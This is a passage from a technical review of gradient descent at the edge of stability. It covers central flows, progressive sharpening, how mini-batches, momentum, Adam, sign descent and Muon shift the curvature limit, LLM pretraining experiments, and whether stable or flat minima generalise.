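dw/dt = −η[∇L − (∇L·∇S/‖∇S‖²)∇S]

The bracket is the loss gradient with its component along ∇S removed, so the central flow is a projected gradient flow. It follows the steepest downhill direction that leaves the sharpness unchanged. The projected gradient still points uphill on the loss, so moving against it never raises the loss. The loss falls more slowly than under plain gradient flow from the same point because the projection removes part of the gradient.

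The formula also shows two separate effects of the learning rate. A larger η moves the parameters along the flow faster, but it confines them to a smaller region by lowering the ceiling 2/η.

The measured loss is higher than the loss on the smoothed path by σ²/η on average, which is 0.01 for the numbers in the table. When several eigenvalues reach the threshold 2/η, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ². Three requirements determine this matrix: no eigenvalue may rise above the threshold, the oscillation must lie in the directions whose eigenvalues are at the threshold, and the matrix must be a valid covariance matrix.

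Cohen and colleagues compared gradient descent with its central flow on six architectures. The three image networks learned a subset of CIFAR-10, and the three sequence models learned to sort. In one run, an image transformer trained with η = 0.01, the largest eigenvalue reached the threshold of 200 around step 2,900, and a second reached it around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to gradient descent's parameters throughout, while plain gradient flow drifted away after the first eigenvalue reached the threshold. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss and the variance of the oscillation in each unstable direction, although individual swings looked erratic.

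This is strong evidence, because nobody fitted σ² to the measured oscillations. The derivation, however, is informal. It assumes that the oscillations are fast compared with everything else, and it takes the fact that sharpness stops at 2/η from experiment. Cohen (2026) marked these steps "Not rigorous!" on the slides for the talk *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*

The central flow approximates training less accurately as the learning rate grows. At very high rates, training sometimes diverges midway, but the central flow never does. Large loss spikes also make it less accurate, and it is usually less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error. It often fails for activations with a kink, such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), because the derivation relies on smooth third derivatives. Computing the flow takes so much computation that it is limited to small networks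 and datasets. The gradient descent version also assumes full batches and no momentum; mini-batches and adaptive optimisers change the stability limit.

### Why the sharpness rises in the first place

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but it does not explain the rise itself, known as progressive sharpening. Cohen argues in the talk that self-stabilisation is a general property of gradient descent, while progressive sharpening distinguishes deep learning.

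The two-parameter network gives a small part of the answer. Under gradient flow, a² + b² grows at the rate 4ab(1 − ab), which is positive while the output ab is between 0 and the label 1. The weights have to grow for the output to reach the label, and the curvature grows with them. For example, sharpness rises from 2.4 to 2.8 along the path that starts at (1.5, 0.5). *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists proofs of progressive sharpening for two-layer linear networks and related simple models, and connects the rise in sharpness to networks learning features from the data. Simon and colleagues note that proofs now cover deep linear networks too, but no quantitative explanation yet fits realistic nonlinear ones.

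Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, claims a more general answer, that gradient descent is forced towards 2/η from any starting point. The argument rests on an exact identity. If d is the step that gradient descent takes and r is a weighted average of the curvature along that step, then the loss changes by −½‖d‖²(2/η − r). Adding up K steps from an initial loss L₀ to a final loss L_K gives

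average of r = 2/η − 2(L₀ − L_K)/E

where E is the sum of the squared step lengths, and longer steps count for more in the average. The total fall in loss is limited. If E keeps growing, the last term vanishes and the average curvature must approach 2/η.

The result depends mainly on the condition on E. For L(x) = ½x² with η = 0.01 and a start at x = 1, the curvature is 1 everywhere, and gradient descent converges with the curvature far below the threshold. The squared steps sum to about 0.005, so the last term of the identity tends to 199 and the identity correctly gives 200 − 199 = 1.

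The same happens on any loss while the steps are small. Each step then lowers the loss by about ‖d‖²/η, so E is about η(L₀ − L_K), the last term is about 2/η, and the identity puts almost no constraint on the average curvature. To force the average curvature to within 10 per cent of 2/η, E must be ten times η(L₀ − L_K). E does become large at the edge of stability, because the parameters keep swinging back and forth. The identity therefore shows that prolonged oscillation with a bounded loss requires an average curvature near 2/η, but not why a network's curvature rises far enough for the oscillation to begin.

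*Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a similar relation but draws a more modest conclusion. If the loss first falls and then oscillates while the gradients stay away from zero, the curvature along the steps must rise to 2/η "almost by definition". This doesn't explain why networks train this way when a quadratic does not. Litman also concedes that the theorems don't predict how long the curvature stays near the threshold or how the loss falls there.

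Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, looked for the cause experimentally. They trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers, including plain SGD and several forms of momentum (which adds a memory of past gradients). They used large batches of 4,096 images and learning rates from one ten-millionth upwards. Once they rescaled the learning rates for how much each optimiser amplifies a steady gradient, the sharpness curves almost coincided until each run approached its own edge of stability. A convolutional network and an image transformer each produced a differently shaped curve.

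These results suggest that the rise in sharpness comes from the network and its task, and that the optimiser determines only where the rise stops. They also show that sharpness falls when the learning rate is high enough to put the edge of stability below the initial sharpness. The study covers one dataset and no adaptive optimisers, and it doesn't identify which property of a network produces the rise.

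Other proposals identify a mechanism, but in narrower settings. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a model of deep linear networks exactly and traces sharpening to label noise that is unevenly distributed across the outputs. Experiments on realistic datasets supported the link. But the solution applies to fairly small learning rates, and the paper states that it cannot explain the edge of stability.

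*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness of a very small network with logistic loss rises at every step until it passes 2/η, if training starts within a narrow range of weights. The sharpness rises because some examples move closer to the decision boundary, where the curvature of the logistic loss is highest (0.25, compared with less than 0.007 at a margin of 5). This mechanism cannot fully explain the rise in larger networks, because their sharpness also rises with squared-error loss, whose curvature with respect to the output is constant.

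### Convergence proofs for large steps

Proofs that gradient descent converges from above the threshold exist mainly for losses with very few parameters. Gan gives one of the most general for losses of the form l(xy), where two parameters are multiplied and l is a function of the product z = xy. The condition concerns the derivatives of l at its minimum. Gan calls a minimum product-stable if

3(l‴)² − l″l⁗ > 0

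where the primes count derivatives. A negative fourth derivative helps to satisfy the condition, because it means that the curvature of l declines away from the minimum. A large third derivative of either sign helps too.

The proof tracks the output z. When x² + y² is large and η is small, z behaves almost as if gradient descent were acting on l directly, with the effective step size η(x² + y²). If this step size is slightly too large for z to converge to the minimum, product-stability ensures that z settles into jumping between two points, one on each side of the minimum, instead of diverging. If gradient descent were acting on l alone, z would jump between these points forever.

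Splitting z into two factors changes the outcome. As long as z is off the minimum, each pair of steps reduces x² + y² a little, and so reduces the effective step size. The two points move closer together until the minimum becomes stable and gradient descent converges to it. The final sharpness is

2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/(3(l‴)² − l″l⁗)

up to smaller terms. The theorem requires a small enough η and a start close to a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above the threshold.

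Gan shows that binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no classification, satisfies the condition everywhere if the labels are soft, such as 0.8 instead of 1, so that the best output is finite. For a label of 0.8 and η = 0.01, the formula puts the final sharpness about 0.0007 below 2/η = 200. In real training, the sharpness also stays very close to 2/η.

Squared error with two factors falls just outside the condition because the third and fourth derivatives of squared error are zero. Other proofs that Gan cites show convergence for this loss with step sizes up to 4 divided by the sharpness, twice the classical limit. But the sharpness then ends well below the threshold, as in the catapult example, where it began near 22 and finished at 17.7 instead of 20. Adding depth restores the realistic behaviour. The loss (xⁿyⁿ − a)², which corresponds to a network with 2n layers that share two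 weights, is product-stable for all n ≥ 2 and a > 0.

Earlier results covered losses that are symmetric about their minimum and grow more slowly than a parabola, and Gan's condition includes these losses if they are smooth enough. In logistic regression on perfectly separable data, the loss instead has no minimum at finite weights and keeps flattening as the weights grow, so the unstable phase ends by itself. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* adds a convergence result at and beyond the edge of stability for data that no straight line can separate.

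None of these proofs covers a network of ordinary size. Gan's analysis starts with the parameters already near a minimum at the edge, so it does not address how training gets there. As a first check on a larger network, Gan trained one with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.02. A multi-parameter version of product-stability was strongly positive while the sharpness oscillated around 2/η. No theorem yet shows that such values guarantee convergence.

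## How mini-batches, momentum and adaptive optimisers change the stability limit

Instead of using full-batch gradient descent, most practitioners estimate each gradient from a small batch, and many add momentum or use an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which gives every parameter its own step size. Each of these choices changes the maximum curvature at which training stays stable, and some also change how that curvature must be measured.

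### Batch sharpness

With mini-batches, the sharpness of the full training loss settles below 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* reports experiments on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, where this threshold is 200. The sharpness of a small fully connected network settled at about 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network, it settled at about 202 with full batches and 131 with batches of 50.

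A loss with two parameters and two batches shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is 100x² on the first batch and 100y² on the second. The full loss is their average, 50x² + 50y², which has curvature 100 in every direction, so full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.01 reaches the minimum in one step. But an SGD step on the first batch multiplies x by 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1, and a step on the second does the same to y. SGD therefore never gets closer to the minimum, and with a slightly larger step size it diverges. It is at its stability limit even though the full-batch sharpness is only half of 2/η.

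Andreyev and Beneventano proposed a measure in 2024 that captures this limit. Batch sharpness is the curvature of a batch's own loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over random batches:

batch sharpness = average over batches B of (g_Bᵀ H_B g_B) / ‖g_B‖²

Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch B. In the two-batch example, the batch sharpness is 200, exactly 2/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier findings. Under plain SGD, batch sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays there. If it exceeds 2/η by a fixed margin, SGD on the quadratic approximation is certain to diverge.

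Changing the batch size mid-run helps to separate the two measures. Reducing it raises the batch sharpness but leaves the full-batch sharpness the same at that moment, because the training loss has not changed. When Andreyev and colleagues did this in a run with momentum, the loss spiked, which the full-batch sharpness alone could not have predicted, and then recovered as the batch sharpness settled again.

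### The sharpness gap

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* explains the gap between the full-batch sharpness and 2/η by adding noise to the two rules for self-stabilisation, the process in which oscillation pushes the sharpness back down:

x → −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

As before, x is the displacement along the sharpest direction, y is the sharpness minus 2/η, α measures how strongly descent raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly oscillation lowers it. The new term ζ is the random error in the batch gradient along the sharpest direction, with mean zero and variance σ² (different from the oscillation variance in the central flow).

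The noise adds η²σ² to the average of x² at every step. At a sharpness of exactly 2/η nothing would remove this addition, so the swings would grow and push the sharpness down. The sharpness stops falling once the swings shrink by as much per step as the noise enlarges them. At that point the average of x² is back at 2α/β, the same value as without noise. Setting the shrinkage, about −2ηy × 2α/β, equal to η²σ² gives the size of the gap:

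ΔS = ηβσ²/(4α)

The previous section used η = 0.01, α = 10 and β = 200,000 for full-batch training. With the same values and σ² = 0.2, ΔS = 0.01 × 200,000 × 0.2 / 40 = 10, so the sharpness settles near 190 instead of 200. Doubling the batch size halves the noise variance, which narrows the gap to 5.

The CIFAR-10 experiments support the predicted relationship between the gap and batch size better than the predicted size of the gap. In theory, the gap is proportional to 1/b for batch size b, which gives a slope of −1 on a log-log plot. The fitted slope for the gap was −1.27, and the measured noise variance had a similar slope of −1.21. The product βσ² also tracked the gap across five batch sizes, but only after rescaling to match at b = 50. The absolute prediction depends heavily on how α is measured.

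The theory makes the same assumptions as the full-batch analysis and also assumes that the gradient noise is bounded, so the formula is least reliable for very small batches, where the gap is widest. The closed form also requires α, β and the Hessian to stay constant, and x² and y to be nearly uncorrelated. Treating σ² as fixed leaves out the effect in the two-batch example, where the curvature changes from batch to batch.

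### Momentum

Momentum replaces the gradient in each update with a running sum of past gradients:

v → mv + g

θ → θ − ηv

The coefficient m is often 0.9. With full batches, the gradient g along an unstable direction changes sign at every step, so successive terms in the sum partly cancel and leave g/(1 + m). This makes the steps along that direction about half as long as without momentum and raises the limit on the sharpness to 2(1 + m)/η. A random error in one small batch's gradient stays in the sum because the next step does not reverse it. The error eventually moves the parameters by η/(1 − m) times its size, ten times as far as without momentum.

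Andreyev and colleagues found that these two effects move batch sharpness in opposite directions. It settled near 2(1 + m)/η with large batches but near 2(1 − m)/η with small ones. With Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, the small-batch level was the same but the large-batch level was different.

| Method | Curvature limit | Value for η = 0.01, m = 0.9 |
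|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 2/η | 200 |
| Standard momentum, large batches | 2(1 + m)/η | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum, large batches | 2(1 + m)/(η(1 + 2m)) | 136 |
| Either kind of momentum, small batches | 2(1 − m)/η | 20 |

In one dimension they derive an exact limit that covers everything in between. If the curvature has mean a and variance s² across batches, the largest stable step size with standard momentum satisfies

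1/η = a/(2(1 + m)) + s²/(2a(1 − m))

With a mean curvature of a = 20 and no noise, momentum of 0.9 raises the largest stable step size from 0.1 to 0.19. If the curvature also varies across batches with a standard deviation of 20, the same momentum lowers the limit from 0.05 to 0.0095.

The experiments used image networks no larger than ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. With a training set of 8,000 images, batches of 16 or fewer counted as small. Much practical CIFAR-10 training falls in the broad transition between the small-batch and large-batch regimes. For networks with many parameters, the theory shows that momentum with small batches has approximately the same stability condition as plain SGD with step size η/(1 − m). It does not directly prove that batch sharpness controls stability when momentum is present.

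### Adaptive step sizes

RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, keeps a running average ν of the squared gradient for each parameter and uses η/√ν as that parameter's step size. It becomes unstable when the preconditioned sharpness exceeds 2. The preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after each row is multiplied by the corresponding parameter's step size.

Suppose two parameters do not interact and have curvatures of 1,000 and 10. Gradient descent uses one step size for both, and it must be below 0.002 for stability, so the second parameter converges very slowly. Separate step sizes of 0.001 and 0.1 make the preconditioned curvature equal to 1 in both directions. Adam also averages past gradients, which raises the stability threshold for the preconditioned curvature from 2 to 2(1 + m)/(1 − m), or 38 for a momentum coefficient of m = 0.9, according to the formulas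 collected and extended in *The Road Taken* (Lee and Lee, 2026).

Cohen and colleagues describe how RMSProp holds the preconditioned sharpness near 2. This sharpness tends to rise during training because the curvature rises and because shrinking gradients reduce ν, which lengthens the steps. When it exceeds 2, the parameters oscillate. The oscillation lowers the curvature, as in gradient descent, and also enlarges the gradients, which raises ν and shortens the steps. Because its step sizes change, RMSProp reaches the edge of stability even on a quadratic loss, where gradient descent does not.

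The consequences are easiest to see in a simplified version with a single ν for all parameters. At the edge of stability, its preconditioned sharpness ηS/√ν equals 2 on average, so its actual step size is

η/√ν = 2/S

This is the largest stable step size for gradient descent at the current sharpness S, and the optimiser reaches it without computing second derivatives. The nominal learning rate η no longer appears on the right-hand side. In the central flow, the equation for the path averaged over oscillations, η only sets the strength of the sharpness penalty. For example, if ν is the latest squared gradient norm, every step has length η. The parameters then swing between about +η/2 and −η/2 along the sharpest direction, and the penalty is proportional to the squared amplitude, η²/4.

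A higher learning rate therefore often slows progress at first, because it puts more weight on reducing sharpness. Later it speeds training up, because lower sharpness allows larger steps. If the penalty steers training to a region with sharpness 200 instead of 400, the step size 2/S doubles from 0.005 to 0.01. To test this, Cohen and colleagues ran a version of the flow without the penalty. This flow moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and eventually trained more slowly. The same happened with full RMSProp.

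For full RMSProp, once ν has adjusted to the current weights, the step sizes solve an optimisation problem with the constraint that the preconditioned sharpness is at most 2. One term of the objective favours step sizes with a large harmonic mean. The other, proportional to 1/η², favours slower descent. When Cohen and colleagues removed the second term, the resulting step sizes lowered the loss faster. RMSProp's own step sizes usually beat gradient descent at its largest stable step size, but they sometimes fail to, particularly at low learning rates.

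The RMSProp flow has the same limits as the gradient descent version and tracks the weights somewhat less closely. It leaves out momentum, so it does not cover Adam.

### Sign descent and Muon

Some optimisers also change how step size is measured. Sign descent moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Muon, an increasingly popular optimiser for language models, replaces each layer's gradient matrix with one that has the same singular vectors but singular values close to 1, so the step is about equally large along each singular direction.

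*Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* treats methods such as sign descent and spectral descent, which underlies Muon, as steepest descent under different norms. The size of a step is the largest change to any single parameter for sign descent (the ℓ∞ norm), and the largest factor by which the update matrix can stretch a vector for spectral descent (the spectral norm). The relevant curvature is the generalised sharpness, which is the maximum of dᵀHd over all directions d of size 1 in the chosen norm. With the Euclidean norm, it equals the ordinary sharpness.

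Suppose a loss has two parameters that do not interact, each with curvature 100. Its ordinary sharpness is 100. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the direction (1, 1) also has size 1, so the generalised sharpness is 200. If sign descent scales each step by the sum of the absolute gradients and uses η = 0.01, it moves from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and back. This step size is exactly at the stability limit, because 2/η equals the generalised sharpness of 200.

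In full-batch experiments with small image networks and a small text transformer, generalised sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, sometimes slightly above. In training with sign-type steps on all of CIFAR-10, the ordinary sharpness stayed well below 2/η while the generalised sharpness settled near it. These generalised sharpness values are estimates, because finding the exact maximum under the ℓ∞ norm is NP-hard and the search used in the experiments can miss it.

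### Different routes to the edge

The thresholds so far describe the sharpest direction, but the optimiser may not step in that direction. Lee and Lee trained one small network on CIFAR-10 with 13 full-batch optimisers, at five learning rates each. They divided the measured sharpness, preconditioned where appropriate, by its predicted limit. This ratio should be close to 1 at the edge of stability, but typical values ranged from 0.79 to 21.07. Even for plain gradient descent, it rose from 0.90 to 1.62 as the learning rate increased. The highest value came from AdaGrad, an adaptive method that accumulates all past squared gradients instead of averaging recent ones.

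They then measured the curvature along each actual step and compared the loss it added with the decrease predicted from the gradient alone. The result, called the realised edge of stability, was 1.002 for the same AdaGrad run and 0.98 for gradient descent. AdaGrad could train where the sharpness was far above the predicted limit because its steps mostly avoided the sharpest direction. Adam was close to 1 on both measures, but only because two departures from the simple theory cancelled. Its steps did not exactly follow the sharpest direction, and its averaged gradient was not exactly in phase with the oscillation.

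Much of the agreement on the new measure comes from its definition. For an update u, gradient g, learning rate η and change in loss ΔL, it equals 1 + ΔL/(η g·u), so it is close to 1 whenever the loss changes much less than the gradient predicts, whatever the reason. The measure is still a useful diagnostic because it requires no second derivatives. In one test, computing it took about 5 milliseconds per step, compared with 110 for the sharpness ratio.

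### Language models

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs. Their models had 43 to 787 million parameters and were trained with AdamW, a standard version of Adam with weight decay. At each checkpoint, the researchers replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at several step sizes. They counted a model as being at the edge of stability if the simulation stayed bounded at the real step size but diverged at a slightly larger one. In one example, it diverged at 1.2 times the real step size.

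They first had to remove another source of divergence. The loss of these models always curved slightly downwards in some directions, though after warm-up this negative curvature was at most a tenth of the largest positive curvature. An optimiser diverges at any step size on a quadratic that curves downwards, so they added just enough upward curvature to cancel it.

With that correction, many but not all checkpoints were at the edge. Training could leave the edge when the learning rate decayed. It sometimes returned after a moderate cut, as the stability limit fell back towards the new learning rate, but after a large enough cut it did not return for the rest of the run.

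Small batches could also keep training away from the edge. Across five datasets, Cai and colleagues found that the batch size at which the edge appeared tended to rise with the largest batch size that still gave a near-optimal final loss. They changed the learning rate and other settings along with the batch size, so the result does not isolate the effect of batch size.

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) found the same pattern more directly. In a GPT-style model trained with AdamW at a constant learning rate, preconditioned sharpness rose to the threshold and then oscillated around it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* that the study reports similar behaviour in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

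Chen and colleagues trained language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters with Muon, mostly without momentum. On a parabola at the stability limit, the loss stops changing and every step exactly reverses the one before. In the 130-million-parameter runs, generalised sharpness approached 2/η and the expected change in loss from a single step was near zero, but successive steps were almost at right angles. Their median cosine was between −0.048 and −0.032, where an exact reversal would give −1. With momentum of 0.95 the median cosine was 0.712, so successive steps pointed in broadly similar directions. The rise in generalised sharpness is more informative than the near-zero change in loss, which is weak evidence of an edge for the same reason as Lee and Lee's realised edge.

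### What this means for training settings

Learning rates above the stability limit can still be useful. Chen and colleagues doubled the learning rate partway through training in models with 22 and 130 million parameters. The loss rose at first, but both models finished with a lower validation loss than runs that kept the original rate. They have not yet repeated this across independent random seeds. Going far beyond the limit does harm, however. At the highest learning rate that Cai and colleagues discuss, which was about ten times the estimated stable rate, the final loss was worse.

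Lowering the learning rate late in training also removes the part of the loss caused by oscillation. Cohen and colleagues note that the loss on the smoothed path is similar to the loss after this reduction in learning rate.

For small batches, the momentum results support keeping η/(1 − m) constant. Raising the momentum m from 0.9 to 0.95 then requires halving the learning rate η. Andreyev and colleagues saw a loss spike when they raised the momentum this way without changing the learning rate.

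The main evidence for warm-up is still the early fall in curvature that Alimisis and colleagues measured. The language-model experiments add little to it because the standard schedule that Cai and colleagues used already included warm-up over the first 4 per cent of steps, and they did not test training without it.

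## Whether minima that gradient descent can settle in generalise well

The step size limits how sharply the loss can curve where training ends. Many researchers expect this limit to improve the trained model, because they associate flat minima with small errors on new data.

### Linearly stable minima

Close to a minimum θ*, the loss is nearly quadratic. If H is the Hessian there, gradient descent changes the displacement from the minimum by a fixed rule:

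θ(t+1) − θ* = (I − ηH)(θ(t) − θ*)

The minimum is linearly stable if gradient descent under this rule, started within a small distance ε of θ*, ends up within ε of it. As on any quadratic loss, the displacement grows only along directions with curvature above 2/η, so a minimum is linearly stable exactly when its sharpness is at most 2/η. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this result. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) shows that the condition is still necessary for SGD, because the average of the SGD path follows gradient descent. The two-batch example showed that it is no longer sufficient.

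Larger steps therefore leave fewer minima that gradient descent can settle in. On the curve ab = 1, where the sharpness is a² + b², a step size of 0.1 allows any minimum with sharpness up to 20. A step size of 0.5 lowers the limit to 4, which rules out (2, 0.5). At a step size of 1, only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) remain, and above 1 no minimum is stable.

### The case for flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that flat minima generalise better. The usual argument is that the loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for training data. If the difference is a small shift, a model in a flat minimum still has a low loss. At a minimum with sharpness S, a shift of 0.1 along the sharpest direction adds about ½ × S × 0.01 to the loss, which is 1 when S is 200 and 0.01 when S is 2.

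Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2016) supported this idea with experiments in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. Networks trained with large batches ended in markedly sharper minima than those trained with small batches, and generalised worse, by as much as 5 per cent. They proposed that the noise in small batches drives SGD out of sharp minima, while large batches have too little noise to do so.

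A later explanation attributes the gap to the number of updates rather than to sharpness, since larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of passes over the data. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments in which adjusting the number of updates removed the gap completely. It also reports ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, using warm-up and a learning rate scaled to the batch size. The original experiments showed that sharpness and test error rose together, but not that one caused the other.

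### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised the more basic problem that sharpness can change when the network's outputs do not. For example, suppose a network with two positive weights computes a·ReLU(bx). Multiplying b by 10 multiplies the output of the ReLU by 10, and dividing a by 10 cancels the change. The weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) therefore have the same error on any data. Yet for the single training example x = 1, y = 1, the sharpness is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second.

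The same trick can make a minimum of any ReLU network of this kind arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions, so a sharp minimum can generalise well. Dinh and colleagues add that changing how the parameters describe the function can also drastically change the geometry without affecting generalisation.

However, rescaling cannot make a sharp solution arbitrarily flat, as Qiao and Wang (2025) point out in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* While ab = 1, for example, the sum a² + b² cannot fall below 2. The objection also does not affect which functions gradient descent can learn. With η = 0.1 it cannot settle at (0.1, 10), but it can learn the same function by settling at (1, 1). Whether it can learn a function depends on the lowest sharpness among all the weights that produce that function.

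Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, use this limit to ask whether the flattest perfect fits generalise. They study two-layer networks with ReLU and similar activations, on Gaussian inputs whose labels depend on only a few directions. They measure flatness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, not just the largest. One class of bad solutions has first-layer weights that point away from the directions the labels depend on. For ReLU networks, even the best rescaling leaves these solutions about √n times as sharp as the flattest perfect fit, where n is the number of examples. When the labels are a sum of functions of single directions, they also prove that every solution whose sharpness is within a constant factor of the minimum has a small error on new data, provided that label noise is low and the network can represent the target closely.

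Without such assumptions, the flattest solution can generalise poorly. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, find two-layer ReLU networks in which some of the flattest models do not generalise. Algorithms that minimise sharpness also fail in one scenario, but in another they still find a model that generalises, so their success there must depend on something other than flatness. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs convex problems in which flat minima fail to generalise and sharp ones generalise perfectly. Vardhan and colleagues reply that the known counter-examples depend on special discrete inputs, such as vectors of zeros and ones, and would almost never arise with Gaussian data.

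### How stability limits the learned function

A more direct approach is to work out which functions a stable minimum can represent. Mulayoff and colleagues do this for two-layer ReLU networks with one input, trained on squared error. Such a network draws a line made of straight pieces, and each neuron can add one kink where the slope changes. If the network fits the data perfectly and no kink falls exactly on a training point, every stable minimum satisfies

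sum over kinks of |change in slope| × g(position) ≤ 1/η − ½

The weight g(x) depends on the training inputs. It is the smaller of two quantities, one for the data to the right of x and one for the data to the left. For the right-hand side it is

P(X > x)² × E[X − x | X > x] × √(1 + E[X | X > x]²)

where X is a randomly chosen training input. A kink with little data on one side, or with data only just beyond it, gets a small weight.

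The proof uses the fact that, at a perfect fit, the Hessian depends only on the gradients of the network's output at the training inputs. Mulayoff and colleagues minimise the Hessian's largest eigenvalue over all the weights that produce the same function, and find that it is at least 1 plus twice the weighted sum. Stability requires this eigenvalue to be at most 2/η, and rearranging gives the bound. The minimisation covers every rescaled version of the network, so the rescaling objection does not apply.

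If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.0013 at x = 0.8. With η = 0.1 the right-hand side is 9.5, so a single kink at the centre can change the slope by at most 68. With η = 0.5 that limit falls to 11. At x = 0.8, however, the slope could change by about 1,100 even with the larger step. Outside the range of the data g is zero, so stability does not restrict the function there.

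In one experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network until it was close to a minimum and then tripled the step size. The loss jumped, and training ended in a different minimum, where the network's function was visibly smoother. A run that kept the original step size stayed near the first minimum.

Other work extends the link between flat minima and smooth functions to networks with several inputs. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) uses the fact that the first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so a small change to the weights can have the same effect as a small change to the input. A network that tolerates small changes to its weights must therefore, to some extent, tolerate small changes to its input. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023)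 derives a bound on the function itself and finds that this bound closely tracks the effect of the step size on MNIST.

Stability can also exclude useful functions. Nacson and colleagues describe a function that stable networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate well unless the step size shrinks towards zero, although a stable network with two hidden layers can represent it. Sufficiently smooth functions do not have this problem. The example also shows that results for networks with one hidden layer may not hold for deeper ones.

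### Noisy labels with one input

Smoothness helps most when the labels contain random errors, because a network that fits the errors has to bend sharply between neighbouring points. Suppose 1,000 inputs are spaced 0.002 apart between −1 and 1, and the label noise has a standard deviation of 1. To fit every label, the network needs slopes of several hundred that repeatedly change sign, and the sizes of these changes add up to roughly a million.

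Qiao and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot settle at such a fit unless the step size is of order 1/n² or smaller, however wide the two-layer network is. For 1,000 examples, that means a step size of around one millionth. They also extend the bound on slope changes to networks that do not fit the data perfectly, by adding a term that grows with the noise and the network's error. The bound covers any weights with sharpness below 2/η, including points where training has not converged.

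Stable solutions therefore cannot overfit, in the sense that the gap between training and test error disappears as n grows. Away from the edges of the data, the mean squared error against the true function falls as n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors, so ten times as much data cuts the error about sixfold. This rate is close to the best possible for functions with limited variation in slope, and networks in the lazy regime cannot match it.

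The n^(−4/5) rate requires the true function to be smooth enough for the chosen step size, and training to bring the loss below the noise level. Qiao and colleagues observed the second condition in their experiments but did not prove that gradient descent achieves it. The step size also needs tuning, because a very small one lets the network fit noise and a very large one makes it too smooth to follow the true function.

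### What changes with many inputs

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) carries out the same analysis for d-dimensional inputs spread uniformly through a ball of radius 1. Each neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary. Stability again limits a weighted sum of the neurons' sizes, where a neuron's size is the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. If a neuron's boundary lies a distance t from the centre of the ball, its size is multiplied by roughly (1 − t)^(d+2) in the sum.

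This weight shrinks very quickly near the surface. At t = 0.9 it is 0.001 in one input dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten, so a neuron there can have very large weights of its own and barely affect the sharpness.

The gap between training and test error still goes to zero as n grows, at a guaranteed rate of n^(−1/(2d+2)). But Liang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, neither this gap nor the mean squared error can fall faster than

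n^(−2/(d+1))

To halve this lower limit, n has to grow by a factor of 2^((d+1)/2), which means about 45 times the data for d = 10 and about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ times for d = 100. The guaranteed rate is much slower, and halving it at d = 10 takes about four million times the data. The true factor for the worst stable solution at d = 10 therefore lies between 45 and four million.

Weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights, avoids this problem. For solutions that minimise the penalised loss, the gap falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, for any number of inputs d. Halving this upper limit takes 16 times the data. The lower limit for stable solutions falls more slowly than n^(−1/4) once d exceeds 7.

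#### Neural shattering

The lower limit comes from a construction that uses the geometry of high-dimensional balls. The outer tenth of a ball's radius contains 19 per cent of its volume in 2 dimensions, 65 per cent in 10 and almost all of it in 100. The number of separate caps that fit on the surface also grows exponentially with the dimension, so each cap contains very few training points. A neuron active on only one cap can fit those points with large weights, and the network can add many such neurons and remain flat. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, because the neurons' boundaries break the dataset into small pieces.

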